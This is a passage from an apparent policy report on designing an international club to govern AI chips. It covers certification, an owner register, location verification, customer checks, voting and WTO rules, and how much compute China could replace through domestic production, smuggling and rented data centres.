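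A country certificate would also have to cover factories. If a government joined the club, built a chip industry with members' equipment and then left, it could keep making chips for many years. The treaty proposed in *If Anyone Builds It* therefore includes a presumption that members may buy one another's AI chips, but no such presumption for the machines that make them.

The data centre is probably the most useful thing to certify. A chip certificate can be out of date as soon as the chip changes hands, and a country certificate covers careful and careless operators alike. But an auditor can't reliably count chips that have no verifiable identity, and an operator risks little by making a false declaration if its government never punishes one. A data-centre certificate would therefore depend on chip and country certificates.

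### A register of owners

None of these certificates would stay accurate without a record of who owns each chip. In 2024 CNAS noted that neither exporters nor American officials could reliably tell who held AI chips after export. A register would list each chip's serial number, owner and location, and owners would have to report every sale, much as car owners do. An ordinary database could hold these records, so the difficulty would be getting owners to report honestly.

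The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would authorise such a register. The version in Representative Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would let the Commerce Department record the location and current user of each exported AI chip, and require anyone involved in making, selling or guarding the chips to supply that information. The requirements would not apply to chips inside the United States, so a smuggler could buy chips there that the register had never listed and export them without a licence.

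The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had passed it 42 to 0 in March, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). On 3 December the last senator whose approval it needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill. If the final text keeps the deadlines in Huizenga's version, the Commerce Department will have a year to write the detailed rules, so exporters may have no new duties until late 2027.

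The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the Commerce Department would need ten more employees to carry out the bill, at a cost of $12 million up to 2031. Ten people could run a database that companies fill in, but they couldn't visit many data centres to check the entries.

### Checking where a chip is

An inspector who visits a data centre can count its chips, but the owner can move them the next day. CNAS describes a reported case in which a smuggler installed 2,400 AI chips in a Malaysian data centre to fool inspectors before shipping them to China. Video inspections are cheaper, but Avellar warns that an operator could stage them or use AI to fake the footage.

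A cheaper way to keep checking is to time a signal. A trusted server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which replies using a secret key stored inside it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, and the message has to go there and back. If the reply arrives after t milliseconds, the distance d between the chip and the server is therefore at most

d = 200 × t/2 = 100t kilometres.

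Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip should be in Johor, across the strait in Malaysia. A reply after 2 milliseconds would mean the chip is within 200 kilometres of the server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

A slow reply is much harder to interpret. If it takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be in Shenzhen, or it could be in Johor behind a congested network. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is where it should be, but it can't prove that it is in China. A skilled smuggler might also extract the secret key and use it to reply from another computer in Johor. CNAS cautions that commercial chips' security features are not usually designed to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. A chip that is switched off in a ship or a warehouse can't reply at all.

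Researchers have already demonstrated the basic technique on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Two people familiar with Google's operations told Reuters that the company tracks the location of its own AI chips. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the research institute IAPS, which also published Avellar's report, estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

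In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the bill's requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could meet the requirements, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and has not confirmed his account.

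Nvidia's next step supports Foster. On 30 November it announced that "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software. The software runs on the customer's servers and sends readings to a cloud service run by Nvidia. It can also confirm cryptographically that chips from Nvidia's two latest generations are genuine, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It already covers more than 100,000 chips. However, Nvidia has not announced a deadline or, as TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes, any penalties.

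Jacobs observed in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that operators with something to hide could decline the software when it was optional. The new requirement makes that harder for neoclouds that buy openly from Nvidia. A smuggler who buys through a shell company still won't install the software, but if the chips are on a register, officials can see which ones have never reported.

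Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the Chip Security Act, said that exported chips should be "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". Huizenga's text is weaker because it would let companies comply through periodic audits or a trusted company's statement that it can account for all its chips, as well as through timed signals. The text also says that it does not direct the Commerce Department to require a "kill switch" or any physical change to the hardware.

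Critics such as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy argue that location checks would make chips easier to hack. Any program that sends data out of a data centre carries some risk, but the risk is fairly small if the program only takes readings and customers can examine its code, as they can with Nvidia's. The risk would be much greater if the program could also switch the chips off.

### Checking who rents the chip

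Location checks can't detect when someone in another country is using the chips. A developer in Shenzhen can rent chips in Johor, and the checks will correctly show that the chips never left. A club would therefore have to make cloud companies find out who their customers are, as banks must. For the largest projects, the UN's advisers also suggest that developers notify their governments before training a highly capable model, and that cloud companies confirm this before providing the chips.

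The United States has begun to require customer checks through its export licences. Under the January rule, companies in China that buy American chips must screen for unauthorised remote users, according to the Federal Register. Under the November rule, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it provides the computing power of more than about 750 H100 chips to companies based in, or ultimately owned from, China, Macau or 21 other countries, including Russia and Iran. Exporters must also find out how the data centre checks who owns its customers. If the data centre won't tell them, the rule presumes that the exporter knew about the forbidden use.

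The limit leaves some room for evasion. A Chinese company could apparently rent 700 chips from each of three unconnected data centres that mainly serve other customers. It would struggle to train one large model across all three, but it could easily use them to run models it already had.

Identity is harder to check than quantity. Avellar recommends software that searches company filings for hidden owners, but concedes that it can only screen buyers before a sale, not monitor them continuously. According to CNAS, anyone can set up a shell company within days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it. Another bill in the defence package, the AI Overwatch Act, would also restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, but it wouldn't make hidden owners easier to identify.

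### Checking what the chip computes

Even if a cloud company knows who its customer is, it may not know what the customer is doing. It can see how many chips the customer rents and for how long, which might reveal a large training run. It can also compare the declared purpose with the customer's known business. For example, a small hotel chain that rents 5,000 chips should have to explain why. To learn more, an inspector would need access to the customer's code and data, which companies and governments have good reasons to keep secret.

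The UN's advisers describe several ways to check how chips are used without exposing a developer's secrets. Confidential computing, already a feature of the newest chips, lets a developer and an inspector agree on a test, run it on a secret model and see only the result, but it probably can't stop every state from breaking in. Tamper-detecting meters could measure the chips' power use and the traffic between them without revealing the code. Rival governments could also jointly build and guard a data centre. The most optimistic experts think checks built into the chips themselves would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic think they are impossible.

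Some proposals would limit what a chip can do instead of monitoring it. CNAS describes chips that exchange data at high speed with only a fixed number of others, so that nobody could combine thousands of them to train a frontier model. It also describes chips that use up a licence as they work and slow down or stop when it runs out. Foster plans to propose compulsory licences of this kind in 2027. They would let a club slow or stop smuggled chips, which no register can do, but a stolen key or a software fault could also stop honest users' chips.

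American lawmakers have so far been cautious about inspecting how chips are used. An earlier draft of the Chip Security Act mentioned "workload verification methods", and ITI, a technology industry group, objected that even hinting at such reports would make foreign customers distrust American chips, according to Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*. The phrase does not appear in Huizenga's version, and none of the methods listed in that version would reveal what a chip computes.

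### One chip from Taiwan to Jakarta

Suppose a club uses a register, timed signals, customer checks and audits. In 2028 TSMC fabricates a processor for an American company, and a packaging firm attaches the memory. The American company enters the chip's serial number in the register, and Taiwan's authorities issue a certificate. At this point the club has good information about the chip. Someone at the plant might have made a few extra chips without recording them, but the memory makers' figures would probably reveal a large batch.

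An assembler puts the chip in a server with seven others and sells 500 such servers, 4,000 chips in all, to a certified data centre in Johor. The servers are switched off for the three weeks they spend at sea and in a warehouse. Customs officers check the seals and papers, as they would for a parcel of diamonds. If a thief replaces one server with a dummy, the club won't know until the stolen chips fail to send their first reply.

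The chip in Johor replies to the trusted server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, and an auditor counts all 4,000 chips. The operator then rents 1,000 of them to a software company in Singapore. The company's registered owner is Singaporean, and a search of company filings finds nothing suspicious. In fact the company is training a model for a developer in Shenzhen. The November rule covers such arrangements, and 1,000 chips is above its limit, but an exporter needs a licence only if it has reason to know about the arrangement. Every record in the register is true, but the club doesn't know who the real user is or what the model is for.

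Three years later the operator buys newer chips and sells the old ones to a broker in Jakarta, who passes the club's checks. The broker sells 3,800 of them to small Indonesian companies and reports the other 200 as scrap. A scrapped chip stops responding, but so does a chip running in Shenzhen without an internet connection. Auditors would therefore have to rely on the broker's report unless the club had required owners to keep scrapped chips for inspection.

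## Admission, penalties and trade law in a compute club

Suppose investigators find the broker's 200 "scrapped" chips in Shenzhen, and Indonesia's government refuses to act against him. The other members could stop selling chips to Indonesia. But they would need an agreed procedure for making that decision, and the penalty would have to be severe enough to change the government's mind.

No compute club exists yet. The best guides to how one might work are two proposals from 2023 and 2024, an American regulation that the Trump administration withdrew before companies had to comply, and a supply-chain declaration called Pax Silica.

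### Certifying governments

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the more detailed proposal. An International AI Organization would certify governments, and each government would supervise its own companies. To be certified, a state would have to write the organisation's minimum standards into law and show that it could enforce them.

The standards might, for example, require licences for models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, for the companies that train them and for data centres with more than about 1,000 chips. Data centres would have to account for every chip they bought and refuse to serve unlicensed developers. A country too small to build its own regulator could ask the organisation to inspect companies on its behalf, which would keep down the cost of joining.

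Trager and colleagues suggest certifying states only if they ban chip exports to uncertified states and imports of goods made with the help of those states' AI. The Kimberley Process similarly requires its participants to refuse trade with outsiders. Governments usually prefer to let others bear the cost of punishing an offender, but under this rule a government that kept trading with the offender would risk losing its own certificate.

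The chip export ban is much more practical than the import ban. An official can check a chip's serial number, but can't tell by looking at a car whether an unlicensed model helped design its brakes. Trager and colleagues admit that software is harder to control than physical products. Aviation, their favourite precedent, doesn't have this problem. American regulators can ban a country's airlines if its safety oversight falls short of international standards, and everyone can see which airline a plane belongs to.

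Trager and colleagues also cite as a precedent the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses governments' controls on money laundering. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. This is decent evidence that the threat of financial isolation makes governments change their laws, but weak evidence that it reduces money laundering, which Trager and colleagues concede is hard to measure.

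The plan offers members less than the diamond scheme does. A Kimberley participant can generally trade with any other. Under this plan, certification would be necessary for buying chips but probably not sufficient. Supplier states could still refuse to sell for their own reasons, so a government could pay for regulators and inspections and get no chips.

The plan also covers only civilian AI, because its designers expected military agreements to take longer. That expectation is realistic, but the exclusion leaves a gap like the one in the definition of conflict diamonds, since a government could keep its certificate while its army trained the most dangerous model in the country.

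### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) proposes a club whose members would regulate advanced AI to prevent catastrophes, share its benefits with poorer members, and stop outsiders from undermining either commitment. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to the best chips and models.

The shared benefits could include cheap access to models, reserved computing capacity or cash. Like the Montreal Protocol's fund, they would lower the cost of joining. O'Keefe warns that a state might collect chips and model files and then leave, so the benefits would have to be hard to keep after leaving. Reserved capacity in another member's data centre would be harder to keep than a shipment of chips.

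O'Keefe thinks the club could start as a small group of supplier states, like COCOM, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated their Cold War export controls. By his figures, the United States and its democratic allies account for more than 90 per cent of the value of the AI chip supply chain. In the earlier model of the choice to join, put m, the club's share of the market, at 0.9, and suppose an outsider could replace a tenth of its lost trade (k = 0.1). Joining then pays as long as

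c/V < m(2 − k) − 1 = 0.71.

A government would accept rules that cost it up to 71 per cent of the value of its access to chips. If it could replace half of the lost trade, the limit would fall to 35 per cent. These numbers are rough, because a share of the supply chain's value is not the same as a share of the chips on sale. But they suggest that a few chip suppliers could set demanding terms from the start. The diamond scheme needed most of the trade to take part, and still had to keep the cost of compliance low.

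Later proposals differ on how much members should get in return. The treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* favours open chip sales among members, while CNAS (2025) prefers separate partnerships. It recommends that the United States keep working with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia on secure data centres, with safeguards to ensure that neither overtakes the United States in compute. Those safeguards could hold back even a partner that followed every rule.

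### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, days before it left office, the Biden administration tried to sort the whole world into groups of AI chip buyers. Its AI Diffusion Rule placed almost no restrictions on a small set of close allies (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Countries under American arms embargoes faced the tightest restrictions, and most of the world fell in between.

Each country in the middle group could import about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips or their equivalent, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*. Data centres could obtain more by becoming "validated end users", which meant accepting security requirements and American oversight. Companies from allied countries could apply for universal status, and other companies for national status.

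Small orders did not count towards the cap. The rule, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS 2025), limits these orders by processing performance per buyer per calendar year. CSIS converts the limit to about 1,700 H100s. Thirty companies in one country could therefore have bought about 51,000 chips in a year, more than the country's whole allocation, without any of them counting towards it.

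CSIS doubted that BIS could enforce the limits, because BIS relied on buyers to report how much they had already received. A company that had used up its allowance could ask another to order for it. The national caps also gave exporters a reason to apply before they had a firm sale, so that they could reserve a share ahead of competitors. The Kimberley Process has no quotas for its participants to divide.

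The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to comply. The Commerce Department argued in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the requirements would have stifled American innovation. It told its officials not to enforce the rule and left the formal repeal and a replacement for later, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025).

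American companies disliked losing sales, and foreign governments disliked how the rule ranked them. The Hudson Institute reports that critics including the Semiconductor Industry Association called the rule unrealistic and unenforceable, and that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania also objected. The rule capped chip imports by all three, although they are American allies in NATO. CSIS notes that the rule grouped countries by their relationship with the United States. Estonia could not have joined France in the top group just by supervising its data centres better.

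A club with published admission standards would avoid some of this resentment. The companies would still object, because any effective ban reduces some company's sales.

### Pax Silica

The Trump administration's own coalition, Pax Silica, aims to secure supplies of minerals, energy, chips and other things AI depends on. Seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on expanding access to AI, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026).

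The declaration's passages on technology contain no trade rule. In the text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the signatories "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to AI technology. They also acknowledge the importance of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies" on protecting it. So each government keeps its own export rules, and these passages don't entitle signatories to chips or set penalties for misusing them.

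Countries that sign Pax Silica can still be subject to American export licensing. Singapore was a founding signatory, yet exporters still need an American licence to send advanced chips there. When the initiative began, Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of it, said the State Department still took part in reviewing every advanced chip export licence, according to Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative*.

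Pax Silica could still be a useful starting point for a club, since it already includes several supplier states and their customers. The United States could, for instance, drop the licence requirement for signatories that passed an inspection. Governments would then have a reason to accept inspections, which the present declaration does not give them.

### How fast a suspension would bite

A suspended diamond exporter loses its lawful sales at once, but a country that can no longer buy chips keeps the ones it has, so at first its stock only stops growing.

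Suppose the members' compute grows by a factor g each year while the suspended state's stays fixed. After n years, the state has 1/gⁿ of the compute it would have had by keeping pace. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in early 2025 that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. The table shows that rate, a slower one and a faster one.

| Members' yearly growth (g) | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
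|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 67% | 44% | 30% |
| 2.3 | 43% | 19% | 8% |
| 3 | 33% | 11% | 4% |

At Epoch's rate, the state's relative position halves in ten months. Hoarding doesn't help much, because a government that doubled its stock just before a suspension would delay the decline by only ten months.

Chips also fail, and a suspended state could not lawfully replace them. If a tenth failed each year (an invented figure), the state's compute relative to the members' would fall to (0.9/2.3)ⁿ of its former level after n years, or 39 per cent after one year and 6 per cent after three. Failures would therefore contribute much less to the fall than the members' growth.

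Rented access matters far more, and a suspension that doesn't cover cloud services would hardly be worth imposing. Suppose the state's companies own half of the compute they use and rent the other half from data centres in member countries. If the club cuts off the rented half too, the state drops to 50 per cent of the compute it would otherwise have on the first day, and to 3 per cent after three years. If the club bans only chip sales and the rented half keeps growing with the members' compute, the state still has 53 per cent after three years.

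The threat of suspension might work sooner than this arithmetic implies, because investors look ahead. A company planning a data centre in Johor would probably choose another country as soon as it expected Malaysia to be suspended.

However, a suspended state that has fallen behind could still be dangerous. If AI algorithms doubled in efficiency and a tenth of the chips failed each year, the state's remaining hardware could do almost six times as much useful work after three years as when the suspension began. The penalty is therefore much better at persuading a government that wants to compete than at stopping one that wants to build a particular dangerous model.

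### Who decides on a suspension

Suppose the club has 25 members, five of which supply the chips, the memory and the machines that make them. If every member votes, the main options look like this:

| Decision rule | Votes needed to suspend | Legitimacy cost |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | All 25, including the accused | Honest members pay for compliance while offenders protect themselves |
| Simple majority | 13 | Countries that only buy chips can outvote those that make them |
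| Supplier states only | 3 of 5 | Twenty members have to obey decisions in which they had no vote |

The diamond scheme's experience with Zimbabwe and Russia is a strong argument against deciding by consensus, even though consensus looks the fairest. Trager and colleagues add that in practice consensus tends to give powerful states more influence. They also mention permanent seats and votes weighted by the size of each economy. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, reserves places on its board for the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology. Such privileges are unfair to everyone else, but without them the most important states may not join.

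In a chip club, the suppliers would have great power whatever the club's rules. A majority could vote to readmit a suspended country, but it could not make the Dutch government approve a shipment from ASML. The United States has more influence than the other suppliers. The Diffusion Rule applied American licensing to advanced chips that foreign companies made with American technology or software, wherever the chips were going.

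Members without factories would therefore gain most from limits on suppliers' freedom to refuse exports. O'Keefe suggests procedures to restrain the "unilateral impulses" of powerful members. One such procedure would require suppliers to license exports to any member in good standing unless they could show a specific security risk. This would also close the gap in Trager and colleagues' plan, under which a certified state may still get no chips.

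A double majority seems the best compromise for suspensions. If the accused state were a buyer and had no vote, suspending it would take the votes of three of the five suppliers and ten of the other 19 members. This would let the buyers block a purely political suspension without letting the accused and a few allies block a justified one.

The club could also make the penalty automatic. An independent board would decide whether a member still met the standards, and a negative finding would halt exports unless the members voted to overturn it. The WTO similarly adopts its panels' reports unless every member agrees to reject them or a party appeals. Under the club's rule, an offender's allies would have to win a vote to block the penalty. But appointments to the board would be very contentious, and governments with leading AI companies might refuse to show the board their secrets.

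Suspending a major supplier would be hard under any voting rule. If the Netherlands broke the rules, the other members could hardly stop buying from ASML. Trager and colleagues expect that if even a few key markets left, a series of others could follow.

### Whether trade law would allow the ban

A WTO member that the club refused to supply could bring a complaint. The outcome would depend largely on why the club had excluded it.

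The WTO's security exception, as panels now read it, would probably cover a ban on trading chips with a state that was in serious conflict with the members. It also covers goods that supply a foreign military, which would help members defend a ban if the buyer's armed forces were likely to use the chips. But a ban on all outsiders would include many peaceful countries that are excluded only because they have not passed an AI law, and neither argument fits them.

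Trager and colleagues are more optimistic. They think trade restrictions of this kind are compatible with WTO law at first sight, and would probably pass its necessity test if they reduced the risks from AI. They rely on the exceptions for protecting life and health and for security. The life and health exception is a better defence for chips than it was for diamonds, because a pathogen designed with AI in another country could kill people in the members' territory. But on security, they stress that a state may take action "which it considers necessary", and do not discuss the WTO panels that had already limited that freedom.

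A complainant could argue that inspecting data centres would be a milder measure than banning whole countries. If a data centre in an uncertified state passed the same audit as one in a member state, the club would struggle to explain why the first could not buy chips. The Diffusion Rule's validated end users were an example of this approach. A club could strengthen its case by admitting any state that met published standards, and by letting individual data centres in other countries qualify on their own.

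The import ban would be harder to defend than the ban on chip exports. It would treat two identical cars differently because of the software engineers used to design them, and Trager and colleagues claim only that the exceptions "arguably" extend to production methods. Rented compute is a service, and the WTO's separate agreement on services has similar exceptions. But a waiver modelled on the diamond one, which covers only goods, would not protect a ban on renting compute from legal challenge.

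A waiver covering both agreements would remove most of these doubts, but any WTO member that the club excluded could block it. The multilateral export control regimes for missile, nuclear and chemical technology have operated for decades without a waiver, and a chip club could do the same if it limited its bans to real security risks.

The club could at least protect itself against complaints from its own members. If it were founded by a binding treaty, each state could agree in advance not to challenge a suspension at the WTO. This follows Pauwelyn's argument that WTO members may set WTO rules aside among themselves. Such an agreement would have a stronger legal basis than the diamond scheme, which rests on a political commitment.

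Outsiders would have made no such promise. They might win a case and still get nothing while the Appellate Body has no judges. But they could retaliate without waiting for a ruling, for example by restricting exports of minerals that the members' chip factories need.

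## Whether a compute club could leave out China

China is the outsider best placed to retaliate, since it produces many of those minerals. It is also the main target of American chip controls and has its own chip industry. Whether a club could leave it out depends largely on how much of the lost supply China could replace.

In the earlier model, a state gains by joining when m > (1 + c/V)/(2 − k). For China, V is the value of the compute it could get by trading freely, and c is what it would lose by accepting the club's rules. O'Keefe's figure of 90 per cent can serve as m if all the main suppliers take part. The replacement share, k, has to be estimated from evidence about Chinese factories, smuggling and rented data centres.

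### What Chinese factories can make

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, and SMIC, the country's largest chip manufacturer, makes them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reports that SMIC is stuck at the 7-nanometre process, several generations behind TSMC's newest. American and allied export controls keep it from buying the lithography machines and other equipment it needs to advance. Feith, in a Hudson Institute piece, says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. Huawei's latest chip, the Ascend 950PR, still lags Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022.

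The gap in quantity is wider. Feith cites estimates by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, while the United States will make 6.89 million. CFR generously assumed that Huawei would make two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. Huawei's output would still equal 4 per cent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026, falling to 2 per cent in 2027 because Nvidia is growing faster.

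Memory may limit Huawei's output more than SMIC's factories do. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast in 2025 that SMIC would soon have enough capacity for Huawei's processors. But each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese companies have struggled to mass-produce. If the Chinese memory maker CXMT solves this problem in 2027 or 2028, Huawei's output could rise quickly without any advance in lithography.

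TrendForce's *China High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) expects domestic products to take nearly 90 per cent of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026. This is compatible with the evidence above, because that market can be much smaller than it would be under free trade. CFR and IFP both oppose selling advanced chips to China, so they have some reason to stress Huawei's weakness, but their estimates would have to be off by a large factor to change the conclusion.

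### Smuggled and rented compute

Smuggling has probably supplied China with more compute than a club's founders might expect. Juniewicz (2026), in *Diversion and resale*, a report for Epoch AI, estimated that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of all the compute in China and 3 per cent of the world's.

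Juniewicz made one estimate from indictments and press investigations into chips that went missing outside China, and another from reports on the grey market inside it. The medians were about 530,000 and 700,000. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Juniewicz assumed that investigators had found between 10 and 80 per cent of all smuggling. Earlier estimates by CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk are compatible with these, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because Juniewicz borrowed part of the CNAS method and ChinaTalk started from the CNAS result.

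Comparing importers' and exporters' trade statistics is a more independent check, and the same method catches forged diamond certificates. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

None of these figures includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. IFP expects rented compute to reach a quarter of China's total by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) thought rented compute could already be adding more than 60 per cent to what China has at home, which would make it more than a third of the total.

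### An estimate of the replacement share

Suppose China would buy two million B300-equivalents in 2026 if it could trade freely. A club with 90 per cent of the supply would deprive it of 1.8 million. The table adds up how much of this China might recover. It assumes that smuggling continues at Juniewicz's estimated rate for 2025 and that a B300 is worth two and a half H100s. In the first two columns, rented compute is a third of the other two sources combined, in line with IFP's forecast, and in the last it is 60 per cent, in line with King's.

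| B300-equivalents in 2026 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's production | 62,000 | 111,000 | 160,000 |
| Smuggling | 76,000 | 192,000 | 516,000 |
| Rented abroad | 46,000 | 101,000 | 406,000 |
| Total | 184,000 | 404,000 | 1,082,000 |
| Replacement share k | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| Highest cost of joining that still pays (c/V) | 71% | 60% | 26% |

The outer columns combine all the low or all the high estimates, so the truth is probably closer to the middle. The two million is a guess, and if China would buy only one million, the middle value of k doubles to 0.45.

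If the club's rules cost China 30 per cent of V, China would gain by joining once the club had 73 per cent of the market in the middle case and 93 per cent in the high one. A club with 90 per cent would therefore probably be large enough. Closing off rented compute would help a lot, because it would lower k in the high case to 0.38 and the threshold to 80 per cent.

The American rule of November 2026 tries to do this. It treats digitally linked data centres as one when counting the compute they provide to Chinese companies, and the Commerce Department has said it may penalise countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). Martin Lau, president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

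Chinese models are closer to the frontier than these chip figures suggest. Business Standard reports that observers saw Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, as a major step towards the leading American models. The Indian Express describes a study of the published weights of leading Chinese models, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. The study found patterns suggesting that developers had trained the models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed to be sold to China. So smuggled or rented American hardware partly explains why the lag is small, and a club that stopped the smuggling and renting might widen it.

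But training one very capable model doesn't take a fifth of America's compute. If Beijing mainly wants a few models near the frontier, it can replace much more of what matters to it than a k of 0.22 implies.

### American H200 sales and Beijing's refusal

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. It tightened the limits a year later because Nvidia had been designing chips that fell just below them. Nvidia then developed the H20, a weaker chip that complied with the new rules. The Trump administration began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025 but relented in July. China then restricted imports of the chip.

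In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is about six times as powerful as the H20. In January 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule under which it reviews licence applications for such sales case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. The rule requires independent tests and customer checks, and it limits shipments to China and Macau to half of what American customers receive. The US government also collects a 25 per cent tariff when the chips enter the United States for testing.

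Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long argued that keeping American companies out of China would help their Chinese competitors.

Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, thought the policy would fail to meet its own goals. They expected it to help Chinese companies train frontier models in the short run, but not to keep them dependent on American chips, because Beijing was determined to replace those chips anyway. American officials would also struggle to check who used the chips once they were in China. Tang and Tran complained that Washington had never decided whether it wanted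 to cap China's capability, slow its growth or merely influence how it developed.

They were right about dependence. Chinese customs officers received orders to block H200s the same month, according to the newsletter AI Central. Tang and Tran cite reports that Beijing approved some imports only if the buyer also bought Chinese chips, in a ratio known as "70:30". In April the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China.

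The US government kept approving licences regardless, covering nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee data reported in HeadTopics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*. The Chinese government let the first deliveries through in August, to ByteDance and Tencent. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

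Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why. Republic World reported in *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because $2.4 billion would be only $4,000 per chip, and even the older H100 costs about $25,000. Either Nvidia had not counted most of those chips as sales that quarter, or the figure is too high.

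In the model, a government values access to compute about as much as its companies do, but Beijing turned away chips that Chinese companies wanted. It apparently values the chips less because Washington might cut off the supply later, and the reversals over the H20 gave it good reason to. China's government would therefore accept less than the 60 per cent in the table. How much less is unclear, because Beijing may also have been holding out for better chips or trade concessions.

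### When a member sells to the excluded state

A club loses leverage if one of its suppliers sells to the state it is trying to exclude. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the January rule would allow China to buy just under a million H200s. If all had arrived, they would have added about 400,000 B300-equivalents to what China could replace. In the middle case, k would have doubled to 0.45, and the highest cost China would accept for joining would have fallen from 60 to 40 per cent of V.

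Before the January rule, the Institute for Progress made a similar calculation of the American lead. Without exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the compute produced in 2026 as China. Unrestricted H200 sales would shrink that lead to between 6.7 and 1.2 times. The 1.2 figure assumes very high Chinese demand, and the eventual rule capped sales, so the real effect would have been smaller. Beijing's import restrictions then reduced it further.

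The selling government keeps the revenue and the tariff, while every member loses some leverage. BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute* reports that South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers suspended certain shipments to Chinese customers after the November rule. They would have little reason to do so again if American companies then took the orders. Malaysia could also fairly ask why its data centres should accept inspections to buy chips that Washington sells to China.

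A club would therefore need a common rule on sales to outsiders that also binds the United States. The rule could allow sales of older chips, for example, but only if the suppliers agreed. Washington can now change its policy without asking anyone, as it did in December 2025 and again in November 2026.

### Gallium, graphite and rare earths

China can also hurt the club's members by restricting mineral exports. It produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80 per cent of its natural graphite and 36 per cent of its mined antimony, according to US Geological Survey estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Makers of semiconductors, satellites and weapons use gallium and antimony.

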